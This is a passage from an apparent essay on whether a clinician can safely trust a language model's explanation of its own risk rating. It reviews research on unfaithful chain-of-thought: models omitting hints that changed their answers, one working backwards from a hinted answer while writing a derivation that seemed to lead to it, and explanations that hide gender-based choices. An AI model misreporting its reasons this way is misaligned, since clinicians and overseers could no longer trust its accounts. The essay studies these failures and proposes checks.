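| **All five** | **82.6%** | **69.7%** |

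The two methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. In 883 cases, the phrase search and panel counted the hint as acknowledged while Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened only twice. A chain of thought can mention the professor's opinion without presenting it as a reason for the answer, just as a clinician who reads "the referral letter mentions no concerns" doesn't learn that the letter lowered the rating. The choice of method can also reverse comparisons between models, since Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the phrase search and panel but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

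All these rates describe the chain of thought, which the clinician probably can't see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hint in both the chain of thought and the visible answer. Among 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer, such words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4%, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A word search is crude, since "source" or "evaluation" can appear for unrelated reasons. The prompt told the models to select an answer but didn't ask them to explain it, so omitting the hint was not a false explanation. Still, someone who reads only the visible answer would usually not learn about the hint.

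A remark in a document, such as "probably nothing serious" in the referral letter, may also influence the clinician's model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied something similar with 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked the models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and supplied information about what the user would prefer. This information was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The model received the information either in the user's message or through a tool that fetched it.

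When an answer followed the preference, a judge checked whether the chain of thought contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, such decisions appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference, and also less often when the information came through a tool rather than in the user's message. The gap between the rates for the message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same pattern. If the pattern also holds for medical remarks, a model's explanations are especially likely to leave out a reassuring phrase in a letter that the model retrieved itself.

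### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, even though any readable account of a model's computation has to leave something out. They replaced each chain of thought that had failed a hint test with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%. The text had therefore helped produce those answers, even though it didn't mention the hint.

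They also asked how often a model would mention the hint if it had several chances. Suppose that c of n explanations mention it. The chance that at least one of k explanations drawn from them does so is:

*1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint and k = 16, this chance came close to 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Increasing k made little difference when the hint was in metadata or was a set of black squares marking an option.

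The 90% figure is less reassuring for someone who reads only one explanation. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is about 89%, but each reader would still have an 87% chance of seeing an explanation that omits it. Explanations that omit the hint matter for safety because the model could easily have written one of them instead of one that mentions it.

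The clinician's belief about the heart tests can still be true if the explanation leaves out a minor factor. But hint tests count only the cases where the hint changed the answer, so the missing factor in those cases wasn't minor. Suppose the heart tests alone would have led to a medium rating, and the remark in the letter brought it down to low. The clinician would be right that the heart tests mattered, but she wouldn't know why the rating was low rather than medium.

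An explanation can also stay much the same while the answer changes. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted known facts and varied the instructions on how to treat them. In 71 pairs of responses, a model accepted the document's claim in one response and rejected it in the other. The reasoning in these pairs scored 0.784 for similarity, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer twice and 0.140 for unrelated texts. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same three facts about the astronomer Tsutomu Seki in both responses. It then partly accepted the claim that he was a politician in one response and rejected that claim in the other.

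This result shows that the facts a model recites may not reveal why it chose one answer over another. It doesn't show that the complete explanations were false, because Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" before comparing the texts, and a model would use those phrases to report that it had deferred to the document.

Hint tests are also becoming harder to run on the most capable models, because these models more often ignore the hints. If a model ignores every hint, the test can't show how accurately it reports the influences that do affect it. According to an online summary by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the hints reliably, and Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the problem is not universal, since the hints in *Lie to Me* still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

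### Looking inside the model

Some inaccurate explanations would pass any test that uses only inputs and answers. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59, it described carrying digits. Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's internal activity and found a lookup table that the explanation didn't mention. Someone who believed the explanation would still correctly predict the model's answer to 37 plus 59, because both methods give 96.

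The same kind of tracing can show how a hint produced an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would produce 4, but wrote a derivation that seemed to lead to 4.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used another internal method on five small models. They split each model's internal activity into features, which roughly correspond to concepts. They then found the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. Removing these shared features from the direct run lowered the probability of the answer by:

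*Δp = P(answer, features intact) − P(answer, shared features removed)*

Removing the shared features had a much larger effect than removing random ones, so the shared features helped produce the answer. But the model didn't always mention the important ones in its chain of thought. Overlap between the two runs also poorly predicted how much the shared features mattered.

A hospital that uses a commercial model usually can't apply these methods, because it has no access to the model's internals. The clinician only needs to know which parts of the patient's record mattered, which is less than these methods can reveal. She can get evidence about that by changing the record and checking whether the model's answer changes.

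### What a reader can still conclude

An inaccurate explanation may still be partly true. Barez and colleagues distinguish three ways a chain of thought can fail and state what a reader can conclude in each case.

| What goes wrong | Example | How to detect it | What the reader can still conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model argues for an answer that has another cause | It picks the hinted option and never mentions the hint | Add a hint or reorder the options | Nothing reliable about the reason, because the explanation describes a process that did not decide the answer |
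| The model corrects an error without saying so | It gives a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value, 13 | Read the steps and look for inconsistencies | The answer is right, but the stated route to it may be wrong |
| The model takes a shortcut it doesn't mention | It uses a lookup table to add 36 and 59 | Look inside the model | The explanation is incomplete, not false, and is useful once someone has validated it |

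The verdict on the last row seems generous for the addition example. If the model did no carrying, its description was wrong as well as incomplete, because it included a step that never happened. A reader could still correctly believe that the model used some form of addition.

The failure in the first row would be the worst for the clinician. A shortcut would do less harm. If the model used the test results but also recognized the patient as a typical healthy case, the sentence would be incomplete, but her belief about the heart tests might still be true.

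### Predicting answers to similar inputs

If an explanation correctly states what a model's answer depends on, it should help an observer predict how the model will answer when the input changes a little. A test of such predictions doesn't need a planted hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

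The study used 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Most of the datasets came from tables of real records. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. For example, two patients with chest pain might have the same test results but different ages. The model under test predicted whether the first patient had heart disease and explained its answer.

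Five other language models then predicted its answer for the second patient. They first saw only the two records and the answer for the first patient, and then saw the explanation as well. Write A₀ for their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ for their accuracy with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

*NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)*

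For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50. Its NSG was therefore 34.7%, meaning the explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative value would mean the explanations made the predictions worse.

All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Models don't always answer the same question the same way, which made some of the remaining errors unavoidable but explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen 3 32B, an observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the model's explanations.

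NSG also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Across all the models, it was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas. A model's average therefore may not apply to its ratings of heart risk.

For the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user, the kind the clinician reads, improved predictions more than raw chains of thought did. The chains of thought were more than five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find.

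### Whether the explanation comes from self-knowledge

An explanation could improve predictions without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. For example, "The patient is young and has normal test results" is a sensible reason for a low rating, and many models may follow it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

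| Family of the model under test | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. But another model's explanations gave 88% to 95% of the same benefit, so most of the improvement seems to come from reasons any capable model would give. A positive NSG is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the model's actual processing.

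### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened for 6.4% of explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% of those from GPT-5.2. Across the models they report, the rate ranged from about 6% for the best to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which these figures don't cover.

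One highly misleading explanation came from GPT-5.2. The model had to decide what a car should do when staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, and explained that because the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The second dilemma swapped the men and the women:

| | Staying on course kills | Swerving kills | Prediction from the explanation | GPT-5.2's choice |
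|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dilemma | four men | four women | – | Stay on course |
| Second dilemma | four women | four men | Stay on course | Swerve |

The numbers were still equal, so the stated principle implied that the car should stay on course again. GPT-5.2 instead chose to swerve, so the men died in both dilemmas. The explanation didn't mention gender, the only thing that had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question, which makes chance variation less likely.

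But the principle may still have influenced the first choice. Suppose GPT-5.2 has a mild preference for doing nothing and a stronger one for saving women. In the first dilemma both preferences favour staying on course, while in the second they conflict and the stronger one wins. The explanation would then have included a real influence but left out a more important one. A reader would be right to believe that the principle influenced the choice, but wrong to believe that it decided it.

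### Why a wrong prediction is not proof of a false reason

An observer can also predict wrongly because they lack information that the explanation was never meant to give. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. An observer has to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is accurate, the observer also needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

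Errors can also come from the predictors. Without explanations, all five predicted a change in the answer too often. For example, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18.2%. Part of the measured benefit may therefore come from correcting a bias in the predictors. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

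All five predictors were language models, so their results may not apply to people. The volunteers in Hong and Roth's experiment gained only two points, though they predicted a different model's answers to different questions. A predictor can also do well by solving the task itself, so Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the model under test gets the answer wrong.

The 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 does not measure the share of its explanations that are false. It includes some explanations that name a real reason but leave out another. It also excludes any false explanation that leads any of the five predictors to the right answer.

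Changing the suspected cause gives more direct evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code. The code defined a function with inputs named "max" and "min". The name "min" was accurate, but "max" was misleading because the function could return larger numbers. Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The names clearly affected Gemma's answers, whatever reasons it might have given for them.

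A model can also propose the change itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text as little as possible so that their own answer to a question about it would change. They then gave each model its edited text to check whether its answer changed. Larger models succeeded more often, with the success rate rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Models asked to identify their key evidence before editing made smaller edits that matched human judgments better but changed the answer less often. An edit that looks sensible to a person may therefore be a poor guide to what the model relied on.

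### Choosing the comparison cases for one explanation

None of these published rates applies directly to the clinician's sentence. An assessor should test the same model on the same task, with inputs that differ from this patient's record in one or two features. Results from another model don't show how this one behaves, and results for diabetes may not hold for heart disease. A very different patient would test what the model knows about other conditions, and may be too different from this one to matter for safety.

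Changing one feature at a time shows most clearly what matters, but it can miss causes that work together. If the patient's youth and the normal heart tests were each enough for a low rating, changing only one of them would leave the rating the same. Changing both shows that they mattered. Mayne and colleagues allow two changes partly for this reason. They also prefer real records to artificial ones because arbitrary edits can produce patients who make no medical sense.

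For the clinician's patient, a 58-year-old in this version of the example, the comparison set might begin like this:

| Change to the record | What the assessor learns |
|---|---|
| None, but run the model again | How much the rating and the explanation vary by chance |
| Make the heart tracing abnormal | Whether this heart test affects the rating |
| Make the patient 38 or 78 | Whether age affects the rating |
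| Add "probably nothing serious" to the referral letter | Whether a remark lowers the rating, and whether the explanation mentions it |
| Make the heart tracing abnormal and the patient 38 | Whether youth can keep the rating low despite an abnormal tracing |
| Change the time of the appointment | Whether an irrelevant detail affects the rating |

Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses per version, and a full investigation of one behaviour cost them about one or two dollars. They excluded edits that accidentally changed several things at once, and behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story's character being named Anna instead of Sarah. The hospital shouldn't exclude ratings or explanations that shift for no apparent reason, because that instability is one way the clinician could easily have been wrong.

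The assessor has to record how the rating changes and also compare the model's explanation for each version with what the changes revealed about that version. If the 38-year-old with the abnormal tracing gets a low rating and the model again writes that the relevant test results are normal, the rating probably depended on something else, so the assessor should make further changes to that record.

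The explanations an assessor counts depend on the test of safety. For Sosa's test, the assessor counts only explanations that explain this patient's rating with the same sentence. For the wider test, the assessor also counts explanations of similar patients' ratings and explanations that give a different reason, such as age.

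## Reaching a verdict from the error rates

Suppose an assessor has measured how often clinicians misread the model's explanations and how often those explanations are inaccurate. Both error rates cover many explanations, but the clinician has a true belief about only one. Duncan Pritchard, one of the main defenders of the safety condition, has argued that low error rates don't guarantee that her belief is safe.

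### Pritchard's argument

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that generative AI usually gives accurate answers. He still concludes that nobody gains knowledge merely by trusting it. The argument has six steps:

1. Trusting a source involves relying on it to be right.
2. Such reliance is appropriate only if the source could not easily be wrong.
3. A source can be right nearly all the time and still be one that could easily be wrong.
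4. Knowledge also requires that one could not easily have been wrong.
5. Generative AI is usually right but could easily be wrong.
6. A belief that rests only on what generative AI says is therefore not knowledge.

Pritchard supports the third step with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw, so it nearly fails whenever someone pulls the cord. It is reliable only in a statistical sense, and nobody should trust it. He notes that skydivers carry a second parachute, even though the main one rarely fails, because two parachutes could not easily both fail.

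For the fourth step he returns to the lottery ticket, whose owner can't know from the long odds alone that it has lost. If an acquaintance tore up their ticket after thinking only about the odds, even someone who doubts this would be appalled and would complain that the acquaintance didn't *know* it was a losing ticket.

The fifth step is based on the kinds of errors generative AI makes. The AI invents facts, and even sources to support them, then usually withdraws them as soon as a user objects. It can describe one image correctly and fail completely on another that looks identical to a person. Pritchard thinks these errors differ from those of a human expert, who is trying either to be accurate or to deceive. He says they reveal what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference." Training has made accurate answers the default, but the AI also produces false ones easily.

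On Pritchard's view, someone who checks an AI's answer against independent evidence can still form a safe belief and gain knowledge. He limits his claim to current generative AI, though he doubts that AI agents built on the same technology will be different.

### When the subject is the model's own reasons

Pritchard writes about information in general, so applying his argument to a model's explanation of its own rating is an inference. This inference makes a difference in two places.

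Accurate answers are the default because a model learns to imitate what experts write, and experts write a great deal that is true about heart disease. Experts have also written many explanations of why a patient is at low risk, but none describes what produced this model's rating of this patient. Imitating experts therefore helps the model less in reporting its own reasons. The model may have another source of information about itself, since Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its answers slightly better than other models' explanations did.

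The other difference is that independent evidence is harder to find. If a chatbot tells the clinician that two drugs interact, she can look them up. No reference book records why the model rated her patient low. If she challenges the explanation and the model withdraws it, she has two conflicting self-explanations and no better idea which is true. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots already pose a new challenge to the strategies people use to decide whether to believe a source. For a self-explanation, the most useful independent evidence is how the model's rating changes when someone changes the record.

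### Whether occasional errors make every answer fragile

The weak point in Pritchard's argument is the fifth step. His parachute is unsafe because it nearly fails *every time*, which the 1% failure rate doesn't show. Suppose one parachute in a hundred leaves the factory with a torn canopy and the rest are sound. The factory's parachutes also open 99% of the time. A skydiver with a sound parachute could easily have picked a torn one if they all hang on one rack, but not if the factory sent all the torn ones to a club in another country. So the same success rate is compatible with every parachute being flawed, with her narrowly avoiding a flawed one, and with her never being at risk of getting one.

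Epistemic indifference doesn't show which of these a model resembles. Pritchard himself compares generative AI to a thermometer, because neither can believe what it reports. But a good thermometer gives people safe beliefs about the temperature even though it is indifferent to the truth. Whether such beliefs are safe depends on how easily the device could have given a false reading in the circumstances.

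Vandenburgh gives an example in which whether a diagnosis is safe depends on where the model is used. The model distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, its Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, all of its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead and received the same diagnosis.

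Pritchard and Vandenburgh also draw different lessons from 2019 research by Su and colleagues, who changed an image classifier's answer by altering a single pixel. Pritchard cites it to support his claim that AI doesn't see what is in an image. Vandenburgh replies to this kind of worry that people are easy to fool too, for instance with mules painted to look like zebras, but can still recognize zebras at an ordinary zoo. A deliberate trick matters only where someone is likely to try it, so the clinician's belief is not unsafe just because an expert could construct a record that makes the model misreport its reasons.

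### Whether errors cluster

If a model's errors fall mostly in certain kinds of case, its other answers may be safe. Mayne and colleagues looked for such a pattern in highly misleading explanations, the ones that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For each feature of a record, they calculated the relative risk:

*RR = P(misleading | feature changed) / P(misleading | feature unchanged)*

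A value above 1 means that explanations are worse at conveying how the model uses that feature. In the breast cancer data, the relative risk was 1.83 for radiation therapy but close to 1 for the degree of malignancy, which affected the models' answers most. When the models predicted income, the risk was higher for education and occupation, but not for sex, race or age. The errors cluster around certain features, but a clinician couldn't identify those features by asking which matter most or which are most sensitive.

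The clusters can also be large. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model improve computer programs and explain why its changes should work. The mechanism it described matched the measurements 41% of the time when it chose settings for compiling programs, and 90% of the time when it adjusted the training of a neural network. Chacón Sartori thinks the difference arose because the training measurements contained much more information about what was happening. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't have told from the text which task had the less accurate ones. However, the explanations were about the programs, not the model's own reasons, and two tasks can't show how common such differences are.

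*Trustworthy AI* argues that reliability carries less weight for AI than for human judgment, because machine learning makes "strange errors". Vandenburgh doubts that such errors are unique to machines, and thinks their importance depends on how likely people are to encounter them. But strange errors do create a practical problem for the clinician, because she can guess when a tired colleague is likely to leave something out but can't predict this for the model.

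### Evidence from current models

Pritchard doesn't give rates for the errors he describes. Three months after his paper, Google researchers published a test that measures something closer to fragility. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers checked whether 18 models answered correctly once and whether they stayed correct across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family.

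The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. They were consistently right on an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% by model. This partly supports Pritchard, because a model that has just answered correctly may fail when someone asks again or changes a detail. But these models didn't fail at all on most families, which counts against the idea that every answer is fragile. Four repetitions can't rule out rarer errors, but each family was built around a question that at least one model had got wrong, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer failures.

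Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. If the same holds in medicine, a model that reads the heart tracing as an image is more likely to make a mistake than one that receives a typed report of it. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress on the test over the previous six months. None of these questions asked a model to explain its own answer, though, so the results bear more on Pritchard's general claim than on the clinician's belief.

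### What a reliabilist would say

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. If most of the model's explanations are accurate and clinicians usually understand them, the clinician is justified in believing this one, and a reliabilist may require nothing more. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* treats frequent accurate outputs as a sign that an algorithm is reliable. It responds to Humphreys, who argues that egregious errors should count against an algorithm however rare they are.

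Some of the disagreement with Pritchard is only apparent, because a belief can be justified without being knowledge. He also accepts that some philosophers define reliability in a way that isn't purely statistical, and that such a definition might guarantee safety, though he doubts it. The remaining disagreement is over whether the clinician should stop inquiring once she has a justified belief that is probably true.

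A high frequency of accurate explanations can mislead even without close cases. Vandenburgh describes a disease that affects 2% of patients. A model that almost never reports the disease will be right about nearly everyone, even if its answers have no connection with who is ill. The same can happen with explanations. Suppose test results drive 93 of every 100 low ratings, and the model attaches its sentence about normal test results to all 100. The sentence is accurate 93% of the time, but it doesn't help the clinician tell those 93 patients from the other seven.

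Reliabilists can answer that the error rate has to come from the setting where the model is used. According to Vandenburgh, they already ask for evidence such as a record of successful use, because accuracy on test data often exceeds accuracy in practice. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that any claim about reliability should specify the users and the conditions of use. Zhao also separates testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates reliability. Altering a patient's record can reveal faults in the model. But the share of altered records that produce a false explanation isn't the model's error rate, because the assessor chose the alterations to expose faults. To estimate the rate, the assessor needs a sample of the records that the hospital's clinicians see.

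### Combining the two error rates

Suppose that clinicians misread 10 of every 100 explanations and that 7 of every 100 are misleading. The 10 is invented for illustration. The 7 is roughly the share of leading models' explanations that Mayne and colleagues found highly misleading, which is not the share that are false. If the two errors are independent, the share of explanations that clinicians read correctly and that are not misleading is:

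*(1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.07) = 0.837*

That is about 84 in 100. The other 16 divide as follows:

| Out of 100 explanations | Not misleading | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| **Read correctly** | 83.7 | 6.3 |
| **Misread** | 9.3 | 0.7 |

The share of true beliefs may be higher than 84%, because some of the 9.3 misreadings will still leave the user with a true belief, and someone who misreads a misleading explanation may form a true belief by chance.

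The errors may not be independent. Perhaps the model's vaguest sentences are also its least accurate, so that readers misread the misleading ones more often. Write m for the misreading rate, i for the misleading rate and b for the share of explanations with both problems. Then:

*share with neither problem = 1 − m − i + b*

The share is 83% if the two problems never occur together (b = 0) and 90% if clinicians misread every misleading explanation (b = 7%), so correlation changes it by at most 7 points. Correlation matters more to a clinician who has read her explanation correctly. Her chance of having a misleading one is 7.8% if the errors never coincide, 7% if they are independent, and zero if clinicians misread every misleading explanation.

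Misleading explanations can be concentrated among particular patients, which makes a large difference to those patients even if the total stays the same. Suppose 20 of the 100 referral letters contain a reassuring remark such as "probably nothing serious", and all seven misleading explanations are about those 20 patients. Suppose also that clinicians still misread 10% of the explanations in each group.

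| Patients | Misleading explanations | Read correctly and not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with a remark | 7 (35%) | 11.7 (58.5%) |
| 80 without a remark | 0 | 72 (90%) |
| **All 100** | **7** | **83.7 (83.7%)** |

If all ten misreadings also concern the patients with a remark, and the errors are independent within that group, the total rises to 86.5%, but the share for those 20 patients falls to 32.5%.

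The total also depends on who the patients are. If 60 of every 100 letters at another hospital contain a remark, the figure in the table's last row drops from about 84% to 71%, even with the same model and readers.

These figures don't show whether an individual clinician's belief is safe. Suppose her patient's letter contains no remark. None of the explanations for such letters is misleading, but if the referring doctor could easily have added a remark, a misleading explanation was still a close possibility, like a SARS patient in Vandenburgh's example. If the doctor never writes such remarks, the seven misleading explanations have little bearing on the clinician's belief.

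To connect probability and safety, Vandenburgh suggests that the close cases might include every possibility whose probability, given what the model wrote, exceeds some threshold. An assessor could then use error rates to find close cases. But the generality problem returns, because the relevant probability might be 35%, 7% or zero, depending on which patients the assessor groups with this one. And if *only* possibilities above the threshold counted, a lottery win would be too improbable to count, so a ticket's owner could know from the odds that it had lost, which Pritchard would reject.

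### Three clinicians with the same true belief

Ana, Ben and Chloe read the same sentence about a patient: "I rated this patient low risk because the relevant test results are normal". All three conclude that **at least one normal test result counted towards the low rating**. They are right, because the rating depended mainly on the normal heart tests and slightly on the patient's age.

The referral letter contains no reassuring remark, but this doctor often adds one and could easily have done so here. If he had, the model would have based its rating on the remark, ignored the tests and written the same sentence.

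**Ana** accepts the sentence at face value. She correctly takes it to mean that the normal heart tests drove the rating, so she also believes that at least one test result counted. If the letter had contained the remark, she would have believed the same thing and been wrong. Her belief is therefore unsafe even when we test only that one proposition. It also fails the wider test, which includes neighbouring propositions, because she could easily have concluded that only test results counted, when age did too.

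**Ben** uses the e-method and believes only what every reading of the sentence implies, so he avoids Ana's possible mistake about age. But he relies on the explanation as completely as she does, and if the letter had contained the remark, the sentence would have been false on every reading. His belief is therefore unsafe too.

**Chloe** is as cautious as Ben and also tests a changed input. She replaces the normal heart tracing with an abnormal one, leaves the rest of the record unchanged and runs both versions many times. She forms her belief only after seeing the rating rise with the abnormal tracing. If the letter had contained the remark, the rating would have stayed low and she would have withheld judgment. Her belief is therefore safe unless her comparison could easily have given a false positive. It also passes the wider test if she would have checked any other factor the explanation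 named before believing it counted.

To compare how reliable their methods are, suppose no test result influenced the rating in the 7 misleading cases, and at least one did in the other 93. Ana's reading is correct and complete in about 84 cases. Ben's more modest belief is true in 93. Chloe's test sometimes misses a real influence, for instance when a patient's youth would have kept the rating low anyway. Suppose it confirms an influence in 80 of the 93 cases that had one, and in 1 of the 7 that didn't. She then forms 81 beliefs, 80 of them true.

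| | Same-proposition safety | Neighbouring-proposition safety | Reliability of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** accepts the sentence at face value | Unsafe | Unsafe | About 84% |
| **Ben** believes only the common core | Unsafe | Unsafe | 93% |
| **Chloe** also tests a changed input | Safe, unless a false positive was close | Safe, if she would test each factor before believing it counted | About 99% |

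Suppose reassuring remarks in the letter caused all the misleading explanations, and the hospital starts removing those remarks before the model receives the letter. Ben's belief becomes safe on both tests, although he has done nothing differently. Ana's belief becomes safe on the same-proposition test but still fails the wider one, because she could easily have misread the sentence and formed a false belief about age.

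A reliabilist might regard all three as justified in the original hospital, but would have to decide whether 84% is high enough for Ana. On Pritchard's argument, Ana and Ben don't know that a test result counted, because each relies on the explanation alone. Chloe may know, since she also has evidence from the model's behaviour.

Chloe is more accurate than Ben but misses more truths, forming 80 true beliefs in 100 cases to Ben's 93. This would trouble Piller, who wants people to find the truth as well as avoid error. Her result also depends on choosing a suitable change. If she had changed only the cholesterol result, which this model ignored, the rating would have stayed low and she would have learned nothing about the heart tracing.

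## Making the user's belief safer

Ana, Ben and Chloe all believed the same true thing, but only Chloe's belief was safe, because she waited for a test result before forming it. Safety holds a person's method fixed across close cases. Adding a check gives her a new method, so different close cases count. Write T for the check. Her belief that p is then safe if and only if:

*for every case w in C: if she reads an explanation that supports p in w, and T passes in w, then p holds in w.*

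A check can therefore make an unsafe true belief safe, but only if it would have failed in the close cases where p is false. The user's belief must also depend on the result. A clinician who would go on believing the explanation after a failed check still relies on the explanation alone, so her belief is as unsafe as before.

Designers and developers can instead change the close cases. When the hospital removed reassuring remarks from referral letters, Ben's belief became safe even though he did nothing differently.

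### Asking a follow-up question

The easiest check is to ask the model. The clinician can't tell from "the relevant test results are normal" whether age also affected the rating, so she needs a question whose answer depends on that, such as "Did anything besides the test results lower this rating?" Suppose the model correctly replies that the patient's age lowered it slightly. This stops her from concluding that only the tests mattered, the mistake Ana could easily have made. Africa (2026), in *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods*, counts such follow-ups among the advantages of explanations in ordinary language.

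A follow-up question does much less to protect the user from an inaccurate explanation, because the reply is another self-explanation. The model can see its first explanation when it writes the reply, so the two will tend to agree whether or not the first was accurate. If the referral letter had contained "probably nothing serious", the model would have ignored the tests, and it could easily have given the same reply about age. The explanation would have passed the check, and the clinician would still have been wrong about the tests. Africa raises a similar worry about using a model to audit itself, since the explainer and the model it explains share representations and data. The reply is therefore not the independent support that Pritchard asks for.

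Karvonen and colleagues found that such a reply can be of little use. They gave two models questions that contained a hint, such as the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a story from Reddit. After each model answered in line with the hint, they asked it whether its answer would change without the hint. The hint had changed the answer in half the cases.

| Share of "yes" replies | Hint had made a difference | Hint had made no difference |
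|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, moral judgments | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, moral judgments | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 19% | 1% |

In three of the four rows, the reply carried no information about the hint. Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the larger model's transcripts, judged the hint's effect on that model better than the model itself did. It recognized 32% of the moral judgments and 62% of the multiple-choice answers that the hint had changed, and wrongly flagged 3% of the other cases.

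The clinician can partly protect herself by also asking about something that shouldn't have mattered, such as the appointment time. If the model answers "yes" to that too, she can't rely on its "yes" about age.

### Changing an input and running the model again

Anyone who can run the model can change the input and see the result instead of asking the model what would happen. This check addresses inaccuracy because the new ratings don't depend on the model's explanation of the old one. It also helps with misreading because the clinician chooses which test to change and no longer has to work out what "relevant" covers.

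Chloe used a rerun to confirm that at least one test result counted. A few more runs can restore the stronger belief that the e-method made the clinician give up, that the normal heart tests drove the rating. Suppose she runs each version of the record ten times and gets these results:

| Version of the record | Low ratings in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 |
| Abnormal heart tracing and abnormal blood test for heart damage | 1 |
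| Patient aged 78 instead of 58 | 8 |
| High cholesterol | 10 |

She can now believe that the heart tests mattered most. Age may have mattered a little, but chance could also explain a difference of two. If the letter had contained the reassuring remark, the second row would have shown about ten low ratings, and she would have withheld judgment.

She needs repeated runs because a model can respond differently to identical input, as Herrewijnen and colleagues stress. Suppose the model rates this patient low in 80% of runs whatever the heart tests show. If she makes the tests abnormal and runs the model once, there is a 20% chance that it gives a higher rating even though the tests made no difference. A false positive would then be a close possibility, so her belief would still be unsafe after the check. If she runs each version ten times and concludes that the tests matter only when the abnormal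 version gets at least five fewer low ratings, the chance of a false positive falls below 1%. Karvonen and colleagues similarly counted a change as making a difference if it shifted the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as making none if the shift was 15 points or less. They set aside everything in between.

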